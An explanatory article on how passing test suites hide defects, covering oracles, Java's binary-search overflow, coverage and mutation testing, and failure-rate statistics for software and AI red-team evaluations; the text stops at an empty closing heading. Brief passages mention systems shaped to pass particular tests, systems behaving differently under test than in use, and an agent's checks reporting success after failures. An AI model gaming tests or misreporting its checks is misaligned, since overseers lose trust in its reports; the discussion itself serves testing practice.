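# How a passing test suite can conceal hidden defects: proxy failure, the limits of black-box testing, and inspection of internal structure

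## What a test suite checks and what a pass says

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging the results. It is the usual way to find out whether a program works before people depend on it, and engineers test computer hardware and AI models the same way. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. The paper illustrates these with a function that should return true for leap years and false for all others. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. If the input is 1900, the right output is therefore false, and a tester who knows the rule can use it as the oracle.

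For most real programs, the oracle is the hard part of testing, because nobody knows the right outputs in advance and working them out by hand is laborious. An oracle can be an expected value, a second program that does the same job, a rule that every result must obey, or a person who looks at the result. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, classes a test as inconclusive when the oracle cannot establish whether the result is correct.

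A *test suite* is a set of tests, and it passes when the oracle accepts every result. A *specification*, such as the leap-year rule, states what the system must do. Specifications can be wrong about what people need, so *SWEBOK v4* distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of its users.

Suppose a programmer remembers only the first half of the leap-year rule and writes a function that checks whether the year is divisible by 4. The function has a *defect*, which is a fault in a system, whether or not it has yet caused a wrong result. It gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and, by luck, 2000, so a suite that tests only those years passes. For 1900 it produces a *failure*, a wrong result that a defect causes when the system runs. Tests detect failures, but some defects never cause one.

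That is a *false pass*, a pass for a system that does not do what people wanted. A *false fail* is a fail for a system that does, as when a tester writes down "true" as the expected answer for 1900 and then runs a correct function. The statistical names for these errors are best avoided because sources use them differently. ASTQB, which certifies testers, equates a false pass with a false negative in its *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, because the test missed a defect. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, calls it a false positive, because the tests accepted a wrong program.

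### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeated halving. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, which bracket the part of the array where the value could still be. It compares the value with the element halfway between them. If that element is too small, `low` moves to the position just above it; if it is too large, `high` moves to the position just below. The search ends when the program finds the value or the bracket is empty. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, prints the version that he wrote for Java's standard library, which computes the midpoint in the obvious way:

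`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

A search for 31 in the seven numbers 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 31 and 40, at positions 0 to 6, starts at the midpoint, (0 + 6) / 2 = 3. Position 3 holds 17, which is too small, so `low` becomes 4. The next midpoint is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5, position 5 holds 31, and the search returns 5. A search for 9 checks positions 3, 1 and 2, then reports that the value is missing. A careful tester would also try an empty array, an array of one element, odd and even lengths, and values at both ends, and the search would return the correct result each time.

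The defect is in the addition. A Java `int` has 32 bits and can hold whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds the maximum, it wraps round to the bottom of the range, and the program gets the true sum minus 4,294,967,296. So `low` and `high` can both be valid positions while their sum is too large for an `int`.

A bug report in the database of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source Java project, contains a short program that brings this about. It makes an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all of them 0 except the last, which is 1, and searches for the 1. The search works its way towards the right-hand end, with `high` fixed at 1,099,999,999:

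| Step | `low` | True value of `low + high` | Midpoint the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999 | −1,064,671,149 |

The first five midpoints are right. The sixth sum is about 18 million too large for an `int`, so it wraps to −2,129,342,297, and half of that, rounded down, is −1,064,671,149 instead of the correct midpoint, 1,082,812,499. (The code in the bug report halves by shifting the bits one place, which rounds down; division by 2 would give a number one higher.) No array has a negative position, so Java stopped the user's program with an error message containing −1,064,671,149. Bloch adds that the same error in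 C has unpredictable results.

Ordinary tests could not reach this case. The sum overflows only in arrays of more than 2<sup>30</sup> elements, a little over a billion, and even then only in a few searches. In an array of 1.1 billion different values, it overflows only when the search enters the top 1/32 of the positions, so searches for 31 out of every 32 elements still succeed. The edge cases that testers usually try, such as an empty array or a missing value, are unrelated to the size of the sum. Bloch writes that arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006, so the defect could surface without any change to the code.

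Bloch writes that the defect stayed in Java's library for "nine years or so", until it broke somebody's program and was reported to Sun, which then owned Java. His post of 2 June 2006 describes the report as recent, but the one in the OpenJDK database is dated 11 May 2004. The person who filed that report needed 1,200 megabytes of memory to show the failure. Before Java existed, Jon Bentley had published a version of binary search with the same flaw in *Programming Pearls*. He had both proved it correct and tested it, but the flaw went unnoticed for two decades.

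Bloch's fix is to compute `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, in which no intermediate value is larger than `high`. An engineer at Nokia pointed out that Bloch's first suggestion for C and C++ also needed fixing, because the C standard did not guarantee the result.

The test that Java's developers then wrote for this defect can also miss it. Buchholz (2006) explains in a comment in *Big.java* that a proper test "requires too much memory" (1,600 megabytes for an array of bytes and 13 gigabytes for an array of `Integer` objects). Unless somebody requests the full size, the test uses arrays of 1,071 elements, and the old faulty line would pass. The file is still in the source code of Java 25. Buchholz tests lists of more than 2<sup>30</sup> elements separately in *BigBinarySearch.java*, so the gap affects only arrays.

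### The narrow claim and the broad claim

A pass shows only that the oracle accepted the system's results for the tested inputs under the test conditions, but people usually take it to mean that the system works. The conditions matter because, as *SWEBOK v4* points out, a system can respond differently to the same input depending on its state and environment.

Amrollahi and colleagues describe the gap between passing a test suite and being correct in terms of sets. If the checks themselves are right, the set of programs that pass includes every correct program and every incorrect program that satisfies the suite's finite list of checks. A pass shows only that a program is in this set. It is still useful, because the suite has excluded every program that gets any of its cases wrong, and there can be many of these even when the program is short. When Bentley asked his incoming doctoral students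 to write a binary search, most of their attempts were broken.

In practice the pass serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that the two differ because whoever builds a proxy has limited time and resources and has to rely on sampling and rules of thumb. A school examination, for example, can have only so many questions. Competition for a good score can then widen the difference, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

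The best-known remark on the subject is by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970, dated August 1969) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He offered it as a corollary to an argument about hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them during its working life, but its users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A tester who can only try a sample may miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

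"Never" is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all, and the tests then amount to a proof. For example, a computer can run the leap-year function on every year from 1 to 10,000 in a moment, which proves it correct for those years if the tester has a sound oracle. Binary search can't be tested exhaustively, because an array of just ten 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>320</sup> possible contents, and counting only the sorted arrays still leaves far too many to try.

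### How a pass and a defect coexist

Dijkstra's argument concerns inputs that nobody tried, and those account for the binary search. They do not account for every false pass. A system can pass its tests and still be defective in any of these ways:

- The tests do not trigger the defect, or they trigger it and the oracle lets the wrong result through.
- The tests ask for the wrong thing, as they would if the tester and the programmer both believed that 1900 was a leap year.
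- Somebody, or an automatic training process, shaped the system to pass these tests in particular; a function that merely looked up stored answers for the tested years would do it.
- The system behaves differently under test from the way it behaves in use.

More test inputs can reveal a defect that the existing ones do not trigger, but they will not reveal a mistaken requirement if the same tester, with the same belief about 1900, supplies the new expected answers.

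All the tests described so far are examples of *black-box testing*, which judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as examining what an application does "without peering into its internal structures or workings". Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that people cannot convincingly show a mechanism to be correct as long as they treat it as a black box, and that their only hope is "taking the structure of the mechanism into account".

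*White-box inspection* means examining a system's code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves) or its internal activity. A reader who keeps the limit of an `int` in mind can find the defect in the midpoint line without running anything, and the finding holds for arrays of every size. Inspection can also miss a defect. The corresponding line in *Programming Pearls* was in print for two decades, in a program that Bentley had proved correct. He described the line as setting a variable to the average of two others, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not always of 32-bit integers.

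ASTQB uses the term *white-box testing* for techniques in which a tester studies the code to choose the inputs, for instance so that the tests take both branches at every decision point. The verdict still depends on whether the results match what the tester expected.

Inspection also has to be done by someone other than the system. A program can print "all internal checks passed", and an AI model can write a fluent account of how it reached an answer, but both are outputs. The program may print that message even if the checks never ran, and a tester needs an oracle to check the model's account, as with any other output.

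## How a defect survives being executed

Almost every test of Java's binary search executes the faulty midpoint line, usually several times, and passes. Execution is only the first condition for a defect to make a test fail. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (Voas and Miller, about 1992) names three conditions for a failure: an input must make the program execute the fault, the fault must put an error into the program's data, and the error must spread to an output. Voas and Miller call an error cancelled if later steps wipe it out before it reaches an output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) credits Ammann and Offutt with a fourth condition, that the oracle must check a part of the result that is wrong. The usual names for the four are reach, infect, propagate and reveal.

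### One defect and five tests

Suppose a library charges 20 cents for each day that a book is late, halves the fine for children, and never charges more than 500 cents. The programmer misremembers the children's rule as 10 cents off:

```
def fine(days, child):
    cents = 20 * days
    if child:
        cents = cents - 10     # should be cents / 2
    if cents > 500:
        cents = 500
    return cents
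```

Four of these five tests pass, each because a different condition fails:

| Test | What happens | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `fine(10, False)` should be 200 | The program skips the faulty line and returns 200 | Reach |
| `fine(1, True)` should be 10 | 20 − 10 is 10, which is also half of 20 | Infect |
| `fine(60, True)` should be 500 | `cents` is 1,190 instead of 600, and the cap turns either number into 500 | Propagate |
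| `fine(10, True)` should be at most 500 | The program returns 190 instead of 100, and 190 is under 500 | Reveal |
| `fine(10, True)` should be 100 | The program returns 190 | None: the test fails |

The first three tests have the right expected values, so a better oracle would not help them. The cap in the third is an operation that turns many different inputs into few outputs. Voas and Miller warn that such operations tend to cancel errors, and give the example of taking the remainder after dividing a large number by a small one. They advise designers to keep these operations in small, simple modules, and to let modules return more of their internal data than good style normally allows, so that testers can check more of it.

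They also proposed measuring each step for each line of a program. To estimate infection, their tool changes the line and counts how often the program's data then differs from the original's. To estimate propagation, it overwrites a variable with a random value during a run and counts how often the output changes. In their examples, 345 of 1,000 executions cause an infection and 3 of 10 overwrites change the output. If one line had both rates, and half of all test runs executed it once, a single run would have about a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3) of producing a wrong output.

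In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) measured the steps by making 43,577 small deliberate changes, one at a time, to ten open-source Java programs and running the developers' own tests on each changed version. They compared the data in memory with that of the unchanged program when the changed method finished and again when the test finished. Depending on the program, 64% to 94% of the runs that executed a change had wrong data when the method finished. Of those runs, 85% to 93% still had wrong data within the test's reach at the end. The oracle detected the errors less dependably. In nine of the programs, the test failed in 60% to 95% of the runs that ended with wrong data. In the tenth, jline-reader, about 75% of all runs ended with wrong data, but only 22% of all runs failed.

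### The FFmpeg defect

FFmpeg is an open-source library that nearly every major video service uses to encode and decode video. Much of its testing is *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and checks for crashes. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had executed the vulnerable line five million times without catching the flaw.

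*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a defect in FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder works. In H.264, each frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice is a run of small square blocks. One decoding step sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but may use them only if that block belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to. It first fills the table with 65,535, the largest number a 16-bit entry can hold, to mark every position as unassigned. The slice counter is a 32-bit integer and FFmpeg sets no limit on it, so it can also reach 65,535 if a frame has enough slices. The decoder then mistakes an unassigned position for part of the current slice, writes outside the memory it should use, and crashes.

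Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. In the five million executions, the counter evidently never had the one value that triggers the defect, so the comparison gave the right answer each time. The tools executed the defective code, but it never infected the program's state. More of the same testing was unlikely to expose the defect. A frame with 60,000 slices decodes as correctly as a frame with five, so the results would not have shown that a higher count was worth trying.

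The special number dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added H.264. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when they reorganised the code around it. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer has missed it since. Mythos Preview read the source code for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent patches, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg thanked the company for them.

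### Coverage as a proxy

*Coverage* is the share of a program's code that a test suite executes. Line coverage, which is nearly the same as statement coverage, counts the lines executed. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so an `if` is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false. Tools can measure coverage automatically with little effort, and managers can set a target for it.

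The test `fine(60, True)` alone executes every line of the library's function, giving 100% line coverage. Adding `fine(10, False)` brings branch coverage to 100% too. Both tests have the right expected values and pass, but the defect is still there. If a programmer deleted the expected values, so that the tests ran the function and ignored what it returned, coverage would stay at 100%, and the suite would pass for any function that took the same branches without crashing.

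Low coverage is still informative, since a test cannot find a defect in code that it never runs. Researchers have argued for years about whether high coverage means anything. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. They drew 31,000 random suites from these tests, 1,000 of each size (3 tests, 10 tests, 30 tests and so on) for each program, and measured each suite's coverage and the share of small artificial defects it detected.

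When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test suites, coverage was closely correlated with the number of defects caught. For statement coverage, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.95 on Kendall's scale, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Among suites of the same size it was always lower. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size, for the office-document library Apache POI, and to practically zero for the date library Joda Time. Much of the apparent link arose because a suite with more tests both covers more code and catches more defects. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better at predicting how many defects a suite would catch, including one very similar to the kind that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. The two researchers concluded that coverage can show which parts of a program need more tests but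 should not be a quality target.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported that coverage correlated strongly with the detection of artificial defects across 250 Java projects. Gopinath and Holmes later joined Chen and others in trying to settle the matter in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020). They reject the method of comparing random suites of equal size, because developers write tests for new features, reported bugs or gaps, not a fixed number at random. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with anything else. If a developer adds tests to raise coverage, and the suite becomes both larger and better as a result, it makes little sense to credit the improvement to size.

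Chen and colleagues then ran a different comparison on 231 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs. For each bug they built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new, and compared them with the same number of random tests. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the bug, so coverage carries information beyond suite size. But once the tests have covered everything, a developer cannot use coverage to choose the next test, and many of the bugs were still undetected at that point. This fits the FFmpeg case, where the faulty line had long counted as covered. Coverage is therefore more useful for guiding a developer who is still writing a suite than for showing that a finished suite is adequate.

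### Mutation testing

A more demanding way to judge a test suite is to damage the program on purpose and see whether the tests fail. *Mutation testing* goes as follows:

1. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a different operator or a deleted line. These copies are *mutants*.
2. It runs the test suite on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives.
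3. Somebody sets aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so that no test could kill them. No program can identify them all, and doing it by hand is slow.
4. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent.
5. A developer looks at the survivors and writes tests that would kill them.

Take the library's faulty function, with the suite that had full coverage: `fine(60, True)` should be 500 and `fine(10, False)` should be 200. Nobody knows yet that the function is wrong. A tool might produce these six mutants:

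| Change | Results of the two tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `20 * days` becomes `20 + days` | 70 and 30 | Killed |
| `if child` becomes `if not child` | 500 and 190 | Killed |
| `cents - 10` becomes `cents + 10` | 500 and 200 | Survives |
| The line `cents = cents - 10` disappears | 500 and 200 | Survives |
| `cents > 500` becomes `cents >= 500` | 500 and 200 | Equivalent |
| `cents = 500` becomes `cents = 501` | 501 and 200 | Killed |

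The suite kills three of the five mutants that count, so its score is 60%, although its coverage is 100%. Both surviving mutants change the children's discount, so no test depends on what that line does. If a tester consults the library's rule and adds a test that `fine(10, True)` returns 100, the test will fail on the original program.

A careless tester could instead run the program, see that it returns 190, and record that as the expected value. The new test would kill both survivors and raise the score to 100%, but the defect would remain. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) warns against such tests, which check what the program currently does instead of what its specification requires. A mutation score measures how sensitive a suite is to changes in the program, not whether the expected values are right.

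Mutation testing also assumes that tests good at catching small artificial errors are good at catching the errors programmers really make. Just and colleagues supported this in 2014 with 357 real bugs from Defects4J. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, suites that killed more mutants were also more likely to detect the real bug, and the correlation was stronger than for statement coverage. However, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a paper about mutation testing at Google, cites findings that about 27% of real faults had no corresponding mutant among those that tools commonly generate, and that real faults are typically more complex than mutants and rarely equivalent to one. Mutation tools also cannot imitate some omissions. If the library's programmer had never heard of the children's discount, there would be no line for a tool to change.

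Papadakis and colleagues (2018) went further and found that killing mutants had almost no correlation with finding real bugs among suites of the same size. Chen and colleagues show that this result is partly an artefact of the arithmetic. A suite either detects a given bug or does not, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. Its ceiling is about 0.8 if half the suites detect the bug, and 0.58 if 10% or 90% do. For one of the bugs, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect it, so a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Nearly every suite succeeds, whatever its mutation score, and even a perfect relationship would yield only 0.56. (The objection does not apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured a share of artificial defects instead of a yes or no.)

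In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues removed seemingly redundant tests from suites that detected a real bug. Most of the smaller suites still detected the bug when they kept enough tests to kill the same mutants, but detection fell substantially when they kept only enough to preserve coverage. The 27% gap is real, but mutants are a better stand-in for real bugs than coverage is.

In practice, mutation testing produces too many mutants, and few are worth a developer's time. Petrović and Ivanković report that Google's developers at first classed 85% of the mutants they were shown as unproductive, even after the company had cut the number by sampling. Google now uses developers' feedback to suppress the uninteresting kinds. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, notes that Google had generated 1.1 million mutants and shown 150,000 of them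 to developers. Facebook's researchers used a partly automatic method to learn from past bug-introducing changes which kinds of mutation were worth making, and in what context.

*Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which two language models take turns, one writing tests and the other writing mutants intended to pass those tests. The system was better at detecting real defects than conventional search tools and earlier methods based on language models. The paper also cites evidence that mutants written by language models often make the same tests fail as real faults do, which would weaken the objection that mutants are too simple.

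### What different oracles miss

A test suite can fail to kill a mutant even when its inputs are good enough. Du and colleagues estimate that, depending on the program, between 18.5% and 89.4% of surviving mutants had left errors in memory that a stricter comparison could have caught with the same inputs.

The strictest common oracle is an expected value, such as 100 for `fine(10, True)`. It catches any deviation from that value, but only in cases where somebody has worked out the answer. A reference system avoids that work. If the library has an older program that calculates fines, a tester can run both programs on thousands of random inputs and look at where their results differ. This misses any mistake that the two programs share, and it cannot check a feature that the older one lacks.

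An *invariant*, a rule that every correct result must obey, requires neither known answers nor a second program, but many wrong results obey it too. For example, the wrong fine of 190 satisfies both "no fine is above 500" and "a child never pays more than an adult". Fuzzers usually rely on a very broad invariant, that the program must not crash. Carlini and colleagues added AddressSanitizer, which reports when a program uses memory that it should not, and it had given them no false alarms. Such checks would not detect FFmpeg decoding a film in the wrong colours.

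*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment that used several of these oracles on one large program. The AI model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system as a coding agent, editing files and running commands by itself while a person set the goals. The agent also wrote the *toolchain* that turns the source code into a working system: an assembler, a C compiler and a linker. The session records show 113 defects that the agent found and fixed in the system. Of these, 45 had produced no error message, and the machine had continued with wrong data, a wrong picture or an endless loop.

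The toolchain had its own tests, 16 small C programs that the agent compiled and ran. The oracle compared one number, the exit code that each program returned when it finished. For the system as a whole, the agent wrote a test that starts the operating system in an emulator, types commands as a user would, and compares the text that comes back with the expected text. This second test caught several defects that the first had missed:

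- The assembler has a directive, `.dq`, for storing a 64-bit number. It calculated the upper half wrongly, but none of the toolchain's tests used `.dq`. The boot loader does use it, and the machine never got past the first stage of starting up.
- The compiler read the code for the backspace character as the letter b. Every b that a user typed then acted as a backspace, so `build` appeared on the screen as `uild`.
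- The assembler encoded an instruction for reading from the disk wrongly, and each access fetched twice as much data as it should. The defect came to light as a corrupted file system.

Monperrus explains that component tests cover what their author thought of, and here the author had also made the mistakes. The operating system uses whatever it needs, including features that nobody thought to test. But tests that start the whole machine revealed 18 of the 113 defects, fewer than the 40 that appeared when the agent tried to build the system or the 34 that it noticed while reading its own code. The toolchain's tests caught 11. These figures leave out defects that the agent never found, and they come from a single session with one model.

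While the standard human-written tools were still part of the build, the agent could also use them as a reference, comparing its linker's output with theirs byte for byte. Once they were gone, it used a fixed-point test: the compiler compiles its own source code, the result compiles the same source code again, and the two outputs must be identical. This test needs no outside reference, but a compiler can pass it while mistranslating something that its own source code never uses. The operating system served as the check for such errors.

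One assembler defect went undetected because its errors cancelled out in the test. The assembler dropped a number from a multiplication instruction, so programs calculated the wrong position for each array element. A test that wrote values into an array and read them back still passed, because it used the same wrong positions both times. The error appeared only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written. The program read from the wrong positions and could not open its input file.

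Another 12 defects were in the agent's oracles and test scripts. The toolchain's test runner skipped one test that had no expected exit code, and some improvised checks printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed. The agent noticed these by reading the output and repaired them. It also fixed the multiplication, but never strengthened the array test that had passed despite the defect.

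## How much confidence a run of passes gives

Automated tools executed FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without a failure. The value of such a run depends on how often a defective program would fail under the same tests. Suppose that a program fails on a share *e* of the inputs it meets in use, and that a tester draws test inputs at random from the same mix. Each test then passes with probability 1 − e. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that the program passes *k* tests in a row is

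(1 − e)<sup>k</sup>

Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a defect that affects one input in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%. A tester would need about 6,900 random tests for a 50% chance of finding the defect, yet in a million uses the program would fail about 100 times.

### The rule of three

A tester who has seen only passes does not know e, but can rule out large values of it. If e were large, an unbroken run of *n* passes would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of e that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of

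(1 − e)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996. For small e, ln(1 − e) is nearly −e, so after n passes and no failures, e, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*.

The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can only say that its rate is probably below 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models. AdvBench, a widely used safety test, has 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about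 one in 174.

The 95% means that the method sets the upper bound too low in at most 5% of cases. It is not the probability that this particular program has a failure rate below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

### Three billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, each hour can count as one test. US rules for civil airliners require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

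The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many such systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, and they thought this exclusion unreasonable.

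Butler and Finelli (1993) found the same limit at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

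Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to avoid this limit. Engineers often fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the curve. For six experimental programs, the curves implied that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another common approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as before.

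### The value of a pass in Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem states how evidence should change a belief. For a run of passes it can be written as

odds of a defect afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a defective program passes ÷ chance that a correct program passes)

With a sound oracle, a correct program always passes, so the strength of the evidence from a run of passes depends on how likely a defective program was to pass. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a program is correct or that it has the one-in-10,000 defect. After 1,000 passes, the odds of the defect fall from 1 to 1 to 0.905 to 1, so its probability falls only from 50% to 0.905/1.905, or about 47.5%.

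| Passes in a row | Chance that the defective program passes them all | Probability of the defect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

If the suspected defect affected one input in 100 instead, the same 1,000 passes would reduce its probability from 50% to about 0.004%.

Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers in the same way. If rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely at the start, a clean result on 520 prompts leaves about a 7% probability that the true rate is 1%. If the two equally likely rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result leaves about a 43% probability that the true rate is 0.1%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, but rare harms are often the ones that worry people most.

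In reality, a tester has to consider every possible failure rate, not just two. Littlewood and Strigini consider a tester who starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. After any period without failure, this tester should expect a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of getting through another million hours is about 0.1%.

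They concede that few assessors are so ignorant, so they also worked backwards from a desired conclusion to the prior belief it requires. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must have put that chance at 45.8% before the testing began, so nearly all the confidence came from something other than the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting results when no failures have been seen, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

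If the oracle might be unable to detect a defect, no number of passes can reduce the probability of that defect below a certain level. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test equipment cannot detect a certain defect. A program with that defect then has at least a 1% chance of passing any number of tests. Starting from even odds, the probability of the defect cannot fall below about 1%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument after two decades and noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, confidence is limited by doubts about the test equipment and the oracle rather than by the number of tests.

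### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent, that the system stays the same, and that every failure matters equally. They also assume that nobody chose or adjusted the system because it did well on these tests.

The failure rate e depends on both the program and the mix of inputs. For Java's binary search, e was zero for any mix of small arrays, so the formula correctly gives a 100% chance of passing. The bound of 3/n also held, but only for small arrays. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This does not show that the test prompts differ from those of real attackers, which they are meant to imitate, because there is no large public collection of attackers' prompts for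 comparison.

In real use, a system may also attempt the same task many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers have tried an AI agent ten times on each step, and it has failed every time. The paper examines how many attempts the agent could make in use with the testers still able to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. From the same test record, they can make that claim for at least 169 attempts if every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, but the paper's method supports it for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already completed.

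Tests are seldom independent either. Writers of AI safety tests often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation.

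Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between tests can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. But Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice. They also found situations in which a perfect record should give less confidence than a record with a few failures. This could happen, for example, if testers suspect that their equipment is stuck on a single input. A perfect record would be consistent with that fault, whereas a mixture of passes and failures would be evidence against it.

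Software also changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every update to a self-driving car, perhaps one a week, potentially invalidates the miles driven before it, as does every change in the car's surroundings. Carrying the old record over means assuming that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. According to them, gaining confidence in a fix by running the software requires running it for a long time again.

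In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that watches a self-driving car's planned movements and intervenes if one looks unsafe. A false alarm may cause needless braking, while a missed danger may cause a crash. A log that records four failures in 50,000 decisions, but not their types, doesn't show whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The type of failure matters even when a run has none, because the upper bound on the failure rate still has to be compared with a tolerable rate, which is far lower for missed dangers than for false alarms.

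### What testing can establish

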